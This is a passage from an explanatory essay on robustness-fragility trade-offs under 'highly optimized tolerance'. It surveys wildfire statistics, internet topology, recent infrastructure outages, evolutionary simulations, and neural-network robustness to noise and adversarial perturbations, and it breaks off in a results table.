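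Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, made the most detailed comparison with real fires. Carlson and Doyle were among the co-authors. They used records of 4,284 fires on land run by the US Fish and Wildlife Service, 298 in the Australian Capital Territory, 164 in Alaska, and 120 large fires in the western United States between 1150 and 1960, dated from tree rings. All four sets closely matched the resource model's formula for the number of fires larger than l:

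P(l) = A[(C + l)^(−1/2) − (C + L)^(−1/2)]

A sets the overall scale, and C and L are cutoffs for the smallest and largest fires. The formula also fits about 800 fires in Los Padres National Forest in California, where the 15 largest burned half of the total area. With C at 0.1 square kilometres and L at 1,000, it implies that 46% of the fires above 0.1 square kilometres also exceed 0.8, compared with about half in the records.

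But Moritz and colleagues obtained almost the same curve from a simulator with no optimization. It models a mountain range near Los Angeles, using maps of the real terrain and vegetation, local weather records and standard equations for how fire spreads. Eight fires a year start at random, with every place equally likely, and a fire goes out where it spreads more slowly than about 120 metres an hour. The hot, dry Santa Ana winds blow four times a year, for four days each time. The largest fires coincide at least partly with these winds, which carry flames through areas that would otherwise be less likely to burn.

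Moritz and colleagues suggest that natural feedbacks may have suited the real vegetation to local fires over thousands of years, so the simulator may reflect the results of that tuning. They also say that no known process selects among whole ecosystems, and that their findings do not prove that HOT shapes these landscapes. One check would be to run the simulator with the same plants rearranged at random. If the curve stayed the same, the arrangement of the vegetation could not be what produces it.

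Another of their simulations is more relevant to fragility. They made a flammable foreign grass the first plant to grow back after a fire. Each fire helped the grass spread, which made the next fire larger, until most fires covered nearly the whole landscape. A small change in one part of the system thus caused enormous losses. But this doesn't demonstrate a trade-off, because they didn't show that a landscape less suited to its usual fires would have coped better with the grass.

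Even the slope of −1/2 is less certain than these fits suggest. Li and Banerjee (2021), in *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019*, fitted five formulas to a century of California fire sizes. For 2000–2019, a power law with an upper cutoff fitted best on all three tests. For 1920–1999, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, fitted best on two of the tests. With the cutoff, the slope was −0.48 for the later period, close to the resource model's prediction, but −0.70 for the earlier one. Without the cutoff, the slope for the later period was −0.73.

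Other mechanisms can produce power laws. *The emergence of scale-free fires in Australia* links power laws in fire size to vegetation near the percolation threshold. Well below the threshold, the distribution of fire sizes in its model falls off exponentially.

A fitted slope can rule out a particular model, such as the forest version of self-organized criticality, which predicts far too many large fires. But it cannot show that a landscape was tuned when a simulator without tuning fits equally well. It also does not measure what would happen if sparks fell in new places or a firebreak failed.

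### Where the internet keeps its busiest routers

Researchers can examine the internet's structure directly. Albert and colleagues' hub-removal experiment suggested that the internet could survive random failures but would break up if someone destroyed its best-connected routers, the machines that pass data from one link to another. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) argues that the internet has no central hubs of this kind.

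Doyle and colleagues' main evidence is the published map of Abilene, a network that connected American universities. Its backbone joined routers in 11 cities with a sparse mesh of fast, long-distance links. Routers with many connections existed only in the local networks at its edge. They attribute this to hardware limits and cost. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so providers combine the traffic of many users before sending it far. As a result, the routers with many connections are near the users, and each core router has a few very fast links. Most commercial providers keep their maps secret, but Doyle and colleagues say that other academic and commercial networks follow the same pattern.

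To show how much the position of the hubs matters, they drew four small networks with the same list of connection counts. One placed the best-connected routers at the centre, while another, engineered to imitate Abilene, put them at the edge. They then measured how much traffic each network could carry, setting the traffic between two users proportional to the product of their demands. Users with demands of 1, 2 and 3, for example, exchange traffic in the ratio 2 : 3 : 6. They increased all the flows together until some router reached its capacity, and took the total at that point as the network's performance. The engineered network carried 576 billion bits per second and the hub network 4.9 billion, because the central hubs filled up while most other routers were nearly idle.

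Doyle and colleagues next deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the most damaging one left, and rerouted the traffic. The hub network was fragile to the loss of its hubs, but the engineered network withstood even the worst deletions well. After substantial damage, it still carried more traffic than the intact hub network. Losing one of its best-connected routers cut off only the users attached to it. Designing for traffic had also made the network more tolerant of attack. However, some of that advantage comes from its much higher starting performance, and the model's capacity limits put hubs at a large disadvantage.

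The engineered network was, however, much more sensitive than the hub network to random rewiring. When Doyle and colleagues swapped the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links, keeping the number of links at each router the same, the engineered network's performance quickly collapsed. The same swaps hardly affected the hub network, which was already performing badly. Carlson and Doyle proposed a similar test for HOT systems, and the engineered network behaved as they predicted. But cables don't swap ends at random, so the result shows that a good layout is very unlikely to arise by chance, not that it is fragile in use.

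A contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, objected before reading the new paper. The contributor agreed that the hub model fails to describe the internet, but had seen no refutation of the experiments in which removing hubs from measured maps did serious damage. The maps may be wrong, as the contributor acknowledged. Doyle and colleagues point out that one physical connection can carry many virtual ones, which makes some routers look far better connected than they are. But they tested only small invented networks for damage, so their case against the measured maps depends mainly on knowledge of how engineers build networks.

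Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. The protocols are designed to cope with the loss of parts. If a router stops responding, nearby routers send traffic another way, whether the cause is an accident or an attack. A component that stays connected and misbehaves is much more dangerous, because other machines continue to cooperate with it. Doyle and colleagues therefore describe the internet as robust to components "failing off" and fragile to components "failing on". Viruses, spam and floods of fake requests all exploit the openness and automatic cooperation that make the network so adaptable. The paper explains this possible trade-off clearly, but it supports the claim with examples and does not compare the internet with a network that has stricter protocols.

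### Three outages

In several recent outages, a component meant to protect or control the system kept running and spread damage. One began on 19 July 2024 with Falcon, a CrowdStrike security program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor more activity and start earlier, but where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules so it can recognize new kinds of attack without a full software update.

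CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in one type of rule. The definition listed 21 items of information, but the program supplied only 20. The company's tests and its first rules of this type accepted any value for the last item, so the program never had to look it up. When a new rule required a specific value, the program tried to read the missing 21st item, and Windows crashed. A separate checking program had approved the rule because it was also written for 21 items. CrowdStrike did not release the rule in stages, a step that would have limited the damage. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

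Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its services uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file listing the request features it should consider, and Cloudflare sends a new version across its network every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. According to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), a change to database permissions, meant to improve security and reliability, filled this file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200 to stop it from using too much memory. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

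At first, the database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, and they took about three hours to get most traffic flowing. Tools that automatically gathered information about the errors used so much computing power that they slowed the network further.

The Cloudflare outage also allows a rough comparison between customers who relied on the protection and customers who didn't. On an older version of the software, the fault gave every request a bot score of zero instead of causing a crash. Websites that used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while those that ignored it were unaffected. This shows that the protective component caused the harm, but whether it did more harm than good overall depends on how many attacks it had stopped on other days.

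In the third case, the damage spread through a mechanism that normally keeps a service running when a few servers fail. Microsoft's Exchange email service went down for almost 18 hours on 12 November 2026. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) combines traffic data with Microsoft's explanation of the outage. A hidden bug made the servers at a network gateway likely to freeze under heavy load. Traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the gateway 15 hours earlier, and nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was already out of use. As servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the others, and more than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding.

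Redirecting traffic works well when few servers fail. If 14% are out and the rest share the load equally, each carries about 16% more than usual. But if half are out, each carries twice the usual load, and if 80% are out, five times. A system that did not redirect traffic would leave more users without service during small failures but would not pass the overload to the remaining servers. Email programs and phones made recovery harder by repeatedly trying to reconnect, which pushed connection attempts as much as 68% above normal. Servers that came back failed again immediately. According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, Microsoft's tests missed the bug because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic.

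### Why such cases don't test the theory

All three outages fit HOT's description of systems that withstand expected trouble and fail badly in an unexpected way, but almost any large outage would. Well-run systems handle the failures their designers anticipated, often without users noticing, so the failures that reach the news are mostly ones nobody anticipated. This would be true even if protection left some old weaknesses in place and never created new ones.

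The involvement of protective components is weak evidence for a similar reason. Large networks contain many of them, and engineers often give them access to every machine. Suppose that 60% of the components capable of stopping an entire network were protective or controlling. If all such components were equally likely to fail, about 60% of network-wide outages would involve a protective or controlling one, whether or not these were unusually dangerous. I chose these outages because of how they happened, so the share among them can't be used to estimate the share among outages in general. Clusters of outages can also mislead. In November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession, but Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages were probably unconnected.

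The repairs suggest that much of the fragility was avoidable. CrowdStrike added a check to stop the program from reading past the end of its list, and Cloudflare decided to inspect its own files as carefully as those from customers. Neither measure should make the systems noticeably worse at stopping attacks, so these faults look more like ordinary mistakes than a necessary tradeoff for protection.

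The speed of updates is a better candidate for a real trade-off. Suppose a security company sends each update to 1% of machines and waits an hour before sending it to the rest. A faulty update then crashes 1% of the machines instead of all of them, but a new attack has an extra hour to reach the other 99%. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages, accepting some delay in exchange for smaller accidents. Better testing could catch more faulty updates without any delay, but it can't guarantee to catch them all.

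To test whether fast protection makes services more fragile, researchers would have to choose a group of services before knowing which would fail. They could then compare those that send updates everywhere at once with those that release them in stages, provided the two groups were similar in size, traffic and exposure to attack. They would need to count every outage over several years, whether or not an update caused it, and the attacks that succeeded while machines were waiting for updates. HOT would predict fewer successful attacks among the fast updaters but larger losses from faulty updates. If the fast updaters did no worse on faulty updates, or the slower ones were just as safe from attack, there would be no trade-off.

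## Evidence from evolution: does selection for robustness create new sensitivities?

Researchers can evolve many populations from the same starting state, either in a computer or with proteins in a laboratory, expose them to different hazards and see which weaknesses appear. Some of these studies produce the trade-off that HOT predicts. In others, systems that tolerate one perturbation well also tolerate another.

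### Forests that evolve

*Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) replaced the planner of the original forest model with mutation and natural selection. Each organism is a grid of 16 by 16 sites, and its genes specify which sites hold trees. Its fitness is its yield. The simulation starts with 1,000 random grids. In each generation, every grid leaves two offspring, and on average one site in one of the two flips between tree and empty. Any grid with a yield below 0.4 dies. If more than 1,000 remain, only the 1,000 with the highest yields survive.

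Sparks are most common in the top left corner. The site in the opposite corner is about 77,000 times less likely to be hit, and the lower right quarter of the grid gets about one spark in 445.

Half of the grids are "hares", whose fitness in each generation depends on a single spark. The others are "tortoises", whose fitness is their average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by probability. A tortoise's fitness therefore depends partly on disasters that haven't happened yet, which real selection can't act on. But Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the tortoises with hares that mutate slowly.

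Both types evolved firebreaks much like those Carlson and Doyle's planner produced, though the exact positions varied between runs. The hares lost their barriers in the lower right, because an extra tree there helps in almost every generation and a barrier hardly ever does. The tortoises kept a barrier there, so their tree density was lower.

Zhou and colleagues reserved 50 places for each type to keep both in the simulation. The hares held nearly all the other places for long periods. Then a spark in the lower right started a fire that burned so much of each hare's grid that its yield fell below 0.4. At a density of 0.9, this happens when a fire burns more than half of the grid. The hares had become almost identical and the same spark hit them all, so nearly all of them died together. The tortoises spread into the empty places until the hares recovered and displaced them again. In runs without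 reserved places, one type took over within about ten generations, mostly by luck. The tortoises survived indefinitely after taking over, but the hares eventually went extinct.

Mutation and selection produced the same kind of layout in the simulation, which answers the objection that HOT needs a planner. Optimization alone did not cause the extinctions, since selection also optimized the tortoises, but for all the sparks they could face rather than the latest one.

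The hares and tortoises all faced the same distribution of sparks. Zhou and colleagues also describe an unpublished variant with no reserved places and several habitats, each with its own distribution. Where sparks fell evenly, the grids evolved into generalists with a roughly even mesh of barriers, and almost never suffered large extinctions. Where sparks were concentrated in one area, the grids became specialists that did better than the generalists until a rare spark wiped them out. Generalists that had migrated from other habitats then took over, and their descendants became specialists in turn. A lineage's weak point therefore depended on which hazards it had faced. HOT predicts this, but unequal importance alone does not. In *Evolutionary dynamics and highly optimized tolerance* (2005), Zhou, Carlson and Doyle later modelled the effects of different habitats and mutation rates.

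Zhou and colleagues suggest that in real extinctions, too, a disaster's rarity may matter more than its severity. Microbes deep underground may be largely unaffected by meteor impacts that devastate life on the surface. On this view, vulnerable surface species could evolve only because large impacts had become rare. The idea is speculative, and the model leaves out most of ecology, including predators and food chains.

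### Immune memory

A vertebrate's immune system tunes itself to past infections within a single lifetime. It starts with naive cells, white blood cells whose randomly assembled receptors recognize different germs. During an infection, the cells that recognize the germ multiply, and some of their descendants remain as memory cells, which respond faster if the same germ returns. Between infections, the body keeps the combined number of naive and memory cells roughly constant, so memory cells gradually displace naive ones.

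Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, simulated this process with 33,000 cells and 36 possible infections, a few of them common and many rare. They measured the loss from an infection by adding up the amount of germ in the body over the course of the infection. In one example, the first infection caused a loss of 8,860, and a second infection with the same germ caused a loss of 1,525, or 83% less.

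At first, the naive cells protected about equally against everything. The simulated body's expected loss fell with successive infections and was lowest after about 250. By then, many rare infections would have done more damage than at the start. The expected loss then began to rise. After 400 infections, hardly any naive cells remained, and an unfamiliar germ could be catastrophic. Across 600 simulations, the distribution of losses changed from narrow to extremely heavy-tailed.

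This is a true trade-off, because the young and experienced immune systems have the same number of cells. But only the first 250 infections resemble optimization in HOT, where a planner would stop at the lowest expected loss. The simulated body keeps adding memory cells beyond that point, which makes it more fragile and raises its average loss.

The model shares both assumptions that made the trade-off unavoidable in Doyle and Carlson's resource model. The number of cells is fixed, and Stromberg and Carlson made the infections so different that memory of one gives no protection against another. Memory cells do replace naive ones as people age, but Stromberg and Carlson acknowledge that deterioration may also weaken immunity in old age.

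### When sensitivity is an advantage

In the hares and the ageing immune system, sensitivity is a by-product of doing well against common hazards. Selection can also favour sensitivity directly. In 2002, Krakauer and Plotkin analysed hypersensitivity to mutation, which they call antiredundancy. Its opposite is redundancy, as when a duplicate gene takes over from one that a mutation has broken. They conclude that if redundancy carries a fitness penalty, large populations will evolve antiredundancy and small ones will evolve redundancy.

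Selection could favour sensitivity to harmful mutations, because masking their damage lets them accumulate. Suppose that 1% of the offspring in a large population carry a new harmful mutation. If carriers leave half as many offspring as others, they settle at 2% of the population. If a duplicate gene masks most of the damage, so that carriers leave only 5% fewer offspring, they accumulate until they make up 20%. The average loss is 1% in both cases (2% × 50% = 20% × 5%). The population gains nothing from the masking, so selection will favour individuals without the duplicate gene if carrying it reduces reproduction even slightly. In general, the average loss depends only on the mutation rate, a result that Wilke and Adami trace to the geneticists Haldane and Muller in *Evolution of mutational robustness* (2003). Masking can help in small populations, where chance can eliminate the undamaged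 type and leave only carriers.

Antiredundancy makes a mutation more likely to kill the individual that carries it, but the population keeps a larger share of undamaged genomes. Unlike the trade-offs in HOT, this trade-off is between two properties affected by the same perturbation.

In a related case, *Survival of the steepest* (2009) concludes that genes that are hypersensitive to mutation can persist even though they are potentially harmful to the individual. This can happen because many plants and animals produce more young than have room to grow up. If a harmful mutation kills a seedling early, it leaves space that a healthy relative could use.

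Experiments on population size give mixed results. *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate* (Elena, Wilke and colleagues, 2007) studied 160 populations of digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete with one another. After 10,000 generations, organisms from larger populations tended to be less robust to mutation, as Krakauer and Plotkin had predicted, partly because fitter organisms tended to be less robust. But *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* reports the opposite result from a laboratory experiment on real proteins, in which proteins from the larger population tended to be more robust. This may be because robustness carried no disadvantage in that experiment, if selection favored all working proteins equally.

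Small populations may benefit from sensitivity too. Mildly harmful mutations can spread through them by chance and gradually reduce their fitness, whereas a mutation that kills its carrier disappears at once. "If a mutation kills you, this is good from an evolutionary sense," Adami told MSUToday (2017). Whether selection favours sensitivity therefore depends on population size, how much fitness organisms give up to be robust, and how much harm each mutation does.

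Sensitivity can also help a population change quickly. Shin and MacCarthy, in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites, each with a network of ten genes that switch one another on and off. The model represents contests like that between cuckoos, whose eggs imitate those of other birds, and the birds that have to tell the eggs apart. A parasite does best if its pattern of gene activity matches the host's, and a host does best if the patterns differ. Under strong selection, the chance that a single mutation would reverse the whole pattern rose from almost zero to about 8% in both populations.

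The connections that could trigger a reversal were scattered across the network. When one mutated, it stopped being sensitive and others became sensitive. The total sensitivity was far from constant, since the networks had almost none at the start. Each reversal also rescued a population that was losing the contest, so the sensitivity was useful and not a side effect of robustness. Robustness to other mutations increased too. Among mutations that did not reverse the pattern, the share that left it unchanged fell at first but ended above its starting level. *Evolution of Genetic Potential* (Meyers, Ancel and Lachmann, 2005) likewise describes heightened sensitivity to mutation as a way for organisms to adapt quickly when their environment changes.

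### Protection that hides defects

Protection can create a weakness even if it takes nothing away from other defences. In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, Frank (2007) argues that when a mechanism shields a trait from disturbances, defects in that trait do less harm. Selection then often favours a version of the trait that needs fewer resources but performs worse. Over many generations, the organism comes to depend on the protection.

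The protein Hsp90, which keeps unstable proteins working, may be an example of selection for robustness creating a new sensitivity. Wilke and Adami describe experiments on fruit flies and the small plant *Arabidopsis* in which disabling Hsp90 exposed genetic differences that previously had no visible effect. Organisms with Hsp90 therefore tolerate many mutations but are sensitive to losing Hsp90.

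This fits HOT's description of a robust yet fragile system, but showing a trade-off would require a comparison with a lineage that had evolved without Hsp90, which is hard to find because Hsp90 occurs in every kingdom of life. If Frank is right, such a lineage should carry fewer hidden defects, because selection would have removed them. The new weakness would also take generations to develop, so an experiment that adds protection and tests the organism immediately could miss it.

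### Networks that tolerate both mutation and noise

The strongest evidence for shared gains comes from simulated gene networks. *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* (Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner, 2007) defines a working network as one that goes from a given starting pattern of active and inactive genes to a given final pattern. With 20 genes and 200 connections, only about one random network in 200 million works.

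They sampled 1,000 working networks and measured how well each tolerated random mutation and noise. For mutation, they calculated the share of single changes to the connections that left the final pattern intact. For noise, they calculated how often the network still reached that pattern when one gene started in the wrong state. Networks that tolerated mutation better also tended to tolerate noise better, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (identical rankings would give 1). Two other measures of noise tolerance gave correlations of 0.69 and 0.57.

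The correlation makes sense because noise and mutation both change the total signal a gene receives from other genes, which determines whether it switches on or off. A large total protects against both. Suppose five genes send signals to a gene, and all five push it towards being on, for a total of 5. If noise flips one of the five to the wrong state, the total falls to 3, and if a mutation deletes one of the connections, it falls to 4. The gene stays on in either case. But if three signals push it on and two push it off, the total is only 1. Flipping one of the first three then changes the total to −1 and switches the gene off, while deleting one of those connections reduces the total to 0, which no longer holds the gene on.

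Selection can also make networks more robust without rewarding robustness directly. In the simulations by Ciliberti and colleagues, selection only removes networks that fail to reach the final pattern. More of a fragile network's offspring fail, so robust networks gradually take over if the population is large enough and mutates often enough. Evolved networks of 40 genes tolerated about three times the share of mutations that the average working network did. Ciliberti and colleagues say that tolerance of noise also increased, but they don't publish those results.

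But robustness has no built-in drawback in this model, so the model is biased towards finding shared gains, just as the immune model is biased towards finding a trade-off. It also tests only random changes. The most robust of 10,000 sampled networks withstood 98% of single mutations, but anyone free to choose a mutation could pick one of the other 2%.

Ancel and Fontana (2000), in *Plasticity, Evolvability, and Modularity in RNA*, found a similar connection in simulations of RNA, a chain-like molecule that folds into a shape as parts of the chain pair up. Heat can make the molecule switch between several shapes, and a mutation can also change its shape by altering the chain. The shapes a molecule reaches through heat resemble those of its mutants, so selection for molecules that kept a single shape despite the heat also produced molecules that kept their shape after most mutations.

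As the molecules came to tolerate both heat and mutation better, they lost much of their ability to adapt. Ancel and Fontana found that populations became trapped because most mutations no longer changed the molecule's shape, leaving little variation from which a new shape could evolve. This could be a serious weakness if a different shape became necessary.

### Survival of the flattest

Wilke, Adami and colleagues tested whether tolerance of mutation could outweigh faster reproduction. They started with 40 ancestral digital organisms and grew two populations from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, organisms from the populations with the lower rate tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in copying speed. In every pair, the faster organism was at least 1.5 times as fast as the slower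 one, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast.

The researchers then made the members of each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster organism won at low rates, and the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. In one pair, the advantage switched at about 1.25 mutations per copy. Caltech's explanation of the name "survival of the flattest" uses a landscape in which height represents copying speed. The fast organisms occupy a high, narrow peak, where most mutations cause a steep fall. The slower ones occupy a lower but flatter peak, where mutants copy themselves nearly as well as their parents.

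In Wilke and Adami's simplest model, every mutation is either harmless or fatal, and a strain's growth rate is

σe^(−αμ)

Here σ is a strain's copying speed, μ is the average number of mutations per copy, and α is the share of mutations that are fatal. The exponential is the chance that a copy has no fatal mutation. In their example, the fast strain copies itself 1.1 times as fast as the flat strain, but 40% of its mutations are fatal, compared with 20% for the flat strain.

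| Mutations per copy | Growth of fast strain | Growth of flat strain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The earlier calculation about duplicate genes, in which masking damage gave no advantage, assumed that every mutation does some harm, whereas here some do no harm. A strain loses fewer offspring when a larger share of its mutations are harmless, and this advantage grows with the mutation rate.

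The experiment shows a trade-off between speed and tolerance of mutation. It doesn't show that tolerance of one perturbation reduces tolerance of another, because mutation was the only perturbation tested. The mutations were also random copying errors, not edits chosen to do the most damage. A fitness peak, like a minimum in a neural network's loss, can be flat on average but steep in its worst direction. Edlund and Adami report in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* that up to 30% of mutations often became harmless as digital organisms adapted to high mutation rates. About 70% still had some effect, so an attacker would have many to choose from.

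Evidence from living organisms was weaker when Wilke and Adami reviewed it in 2003. In one experiment, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over a population when it started as a tenth of the mixture but not when it started as a thousandth. Researchers had often cited this as a case of slower viruses suppressing a faster one, but the strain might have failed by chance when it was rare, or its success might have depended on how common it was.

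### Shared defences and limited resources

Two conditions explain most of the differences among these results. One is whether both perturbations act through the same parts, so that a single defence can work against both. Strong signals protect a gene from both noise and mutation, and a stable fold protects RNA from both heat and mutation. But a barrier in the top left of a hare does not stop a fire in the lower right.

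Robustness to one perturbation may not extend to another that acts through the same part if the two push it in opposite directions. The controller optimized for rising gain, for example, tolerated a large increase in the machine's gain but hardly any decrease. Stromberg and Carlson likewise mention that vaccination can sometimes make people more susceptible to diseases similar to the one it protects against.

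The other condition is whether defences compete for limited resources. Some parasites and other microbes that live inside cells have lost much of their genome. Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal found in *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* (2011) that these organisms tended to lose duplicate genes while keeping a variety of protein families. Their surroundings are unusually predictable, so this fits the idea that selection removes spare capacity that organisms rarely need.

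But many organisms keep a lot of redundancy. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models* found far more redundancy in published models of gene networks than chance would predict. Organisms can also be robust without it. According to Wilke and Adami, studies of yeast attribute most of its tolerance of mutation to interactions among genes with unrelated functions, and little to duplicate genes.

Hamant (2024), in *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, rejects the premise that evolution optimizes organisms. He points out that plants waste more than 98% of the solar energy they receive, and argues that such inefficiency makes them robust. His argument is a useful warning against assuming that every organism is finely tuned. But a plant that wastes sunlight may still be well optimized for survival or reproduction, which may depend more on water or nutrients. And if robustness does require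 inefficiency, organisms have to give up some efficiency to gain it, which makes trade-offs more likely.

The immune model could produce any of the three possible outcomes, depending on its two assumptions. Currently, memory cells displace naive ones and recognize only one of the 36 infections, so memory strengthens protection against common infections but weakens it against rare ones. If the body could add memory cells without losing naive ones, memory would not change the damage from an unfamiliar infection. If a new germ were similar enough to a past one for the same memory cells to recognize it well, memory would reduce the damage from both.

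## Neural networks and disturbed inputs: gains against one kind of noise, losses against another

Researchers can train the same neural network with and without protection against one perturbation, then test both versions on many other perturbations, which is hard to do with organisms or the internet. They first found trade-offs by disturbing networks' inputs, usually images, and later looked at the weights.

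### Training on altered images

Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, scaled between 0 and 1. To make a network tolerate noise, researchers add a small random amount, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to every number in the training images and leave the labels unchanged.

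Adversarial training trains a network on images with the most harmful alterations a program can find. The program calculates how changing each number in an image would affect the network's loss, then moves all the numbers a small step in the directions that raise it. It repeats this, keeping the altered image within a set distance of the original. Researchers call an altered image that fools a network an adversarial example, and to a person it can look identical to the original.

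The limit can apply to the largest change in any single number, to the sum of all the changes, or to the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Adding 0.01 to all 3,072 numbers and adding 0.55 to one of them are equally large changes when measured by distance. But the first is 55 times as large when measured by the sum, and the second is 55 times as large when measured by the largest single change.

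### Noise against fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained copies of one network in several ways and tested them on 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five severities. For one copy, they used AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations developed earlier to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included them.

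| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise (random specks) | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Changed contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Noise training made the network much better with specks and much worse with fog and contrast changes. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than three points, so that drop can't explain the losses. The drop matters more for the adversarially trained network, where it was nine points. When contrast changed, that network lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary network did (12% against 15%), so only its loss under fog is clearly a trade-off.

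Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by treating an image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies forming the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming the fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so it obscures the fine detail first. A network trained on noise learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disrupt. When the researchers added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. High-frequency noise reversed the result. Filtering out fine detail instead of training on noise had a similar effect, raising accuracy on specks to 74% and lowering it on fog to 82%.

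The alterations that fooled the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, but those that fooled the adversarially trained one were mostly at low frequencies. This shift in weak points is evidence that tuning, and not just unequal importance, shaped the fragility.

Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network tolerated low-frequency noise better, but its accuracy on images with the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, which carry most of an image's content.

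AutoAugment largely avoided the trade-off, improving accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions as well as on unaltered images. In another experiment, varied training helped even against corruptions it had not included. The researchers trained networks on all the corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. These networks did better than the ordinary network on 12 of the 13 corruptions tested this way, although some of the 13, such as shot noise, closely resembled corruptions used in training.

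### Attacks that use different features

For some data, no amount of variety can help. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for artificial inputs from two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many faint features that are weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 faint features, each averaging 0.02 in class +1 and −0.02 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. One alone is nearly useless, but their sum averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the class about 98% of the time.

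An attacker who can change every number by 0.04 can reverse the averages of all the faint features but not the strong one. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 but can move the sum of the faint ones by only 2. A classifier can resist either attacker alone by using the features that the attacker can't reverse, but it can't resist both. The first attack on class +1 and the second attack on class −1 produce inputs that look the same, with the strong feature pointing to +1 and the faint ones pointing to −1. The classifier's average error under the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

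Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are much more complicated than this. On CIFAR-10, their network trained against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value classified 71.0% of images correctly under such attacks. Another, trained against attacks that limit the sum of the changes, scored 66.2% under those. If combining the two defences didn't reduce accuracy, a single network could score 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either attack for each image, but the best one scored 61.1%. Across their experiments, defending against several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with specialized networks.

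That loss comes from combining defences. It is not a loss relative to the ordinary, untuned network, which scored 0% under both attacks. Training against the sum limit also raised accuracy under the other attack to 53.4%, though training directly against that attack raised it more.

Some of the apparent robustness was also false. On a collection of handwritten digits, networks learned to cancel small changes to pixels in a way that left the attack program no slope to follow. A network trained against changes limited by all three measures of size looked robust to such programs, but attacks that don't use slopes cut its accuracy to 52%.

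The evidence for a conflict between rotations and pixel changes is more mixed. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained networks on images rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction, on adversarial examples, or on both. For the last row of the table, they started with rotations and then combined the two, gradually making both harder.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotations | Adversarial examples |
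|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

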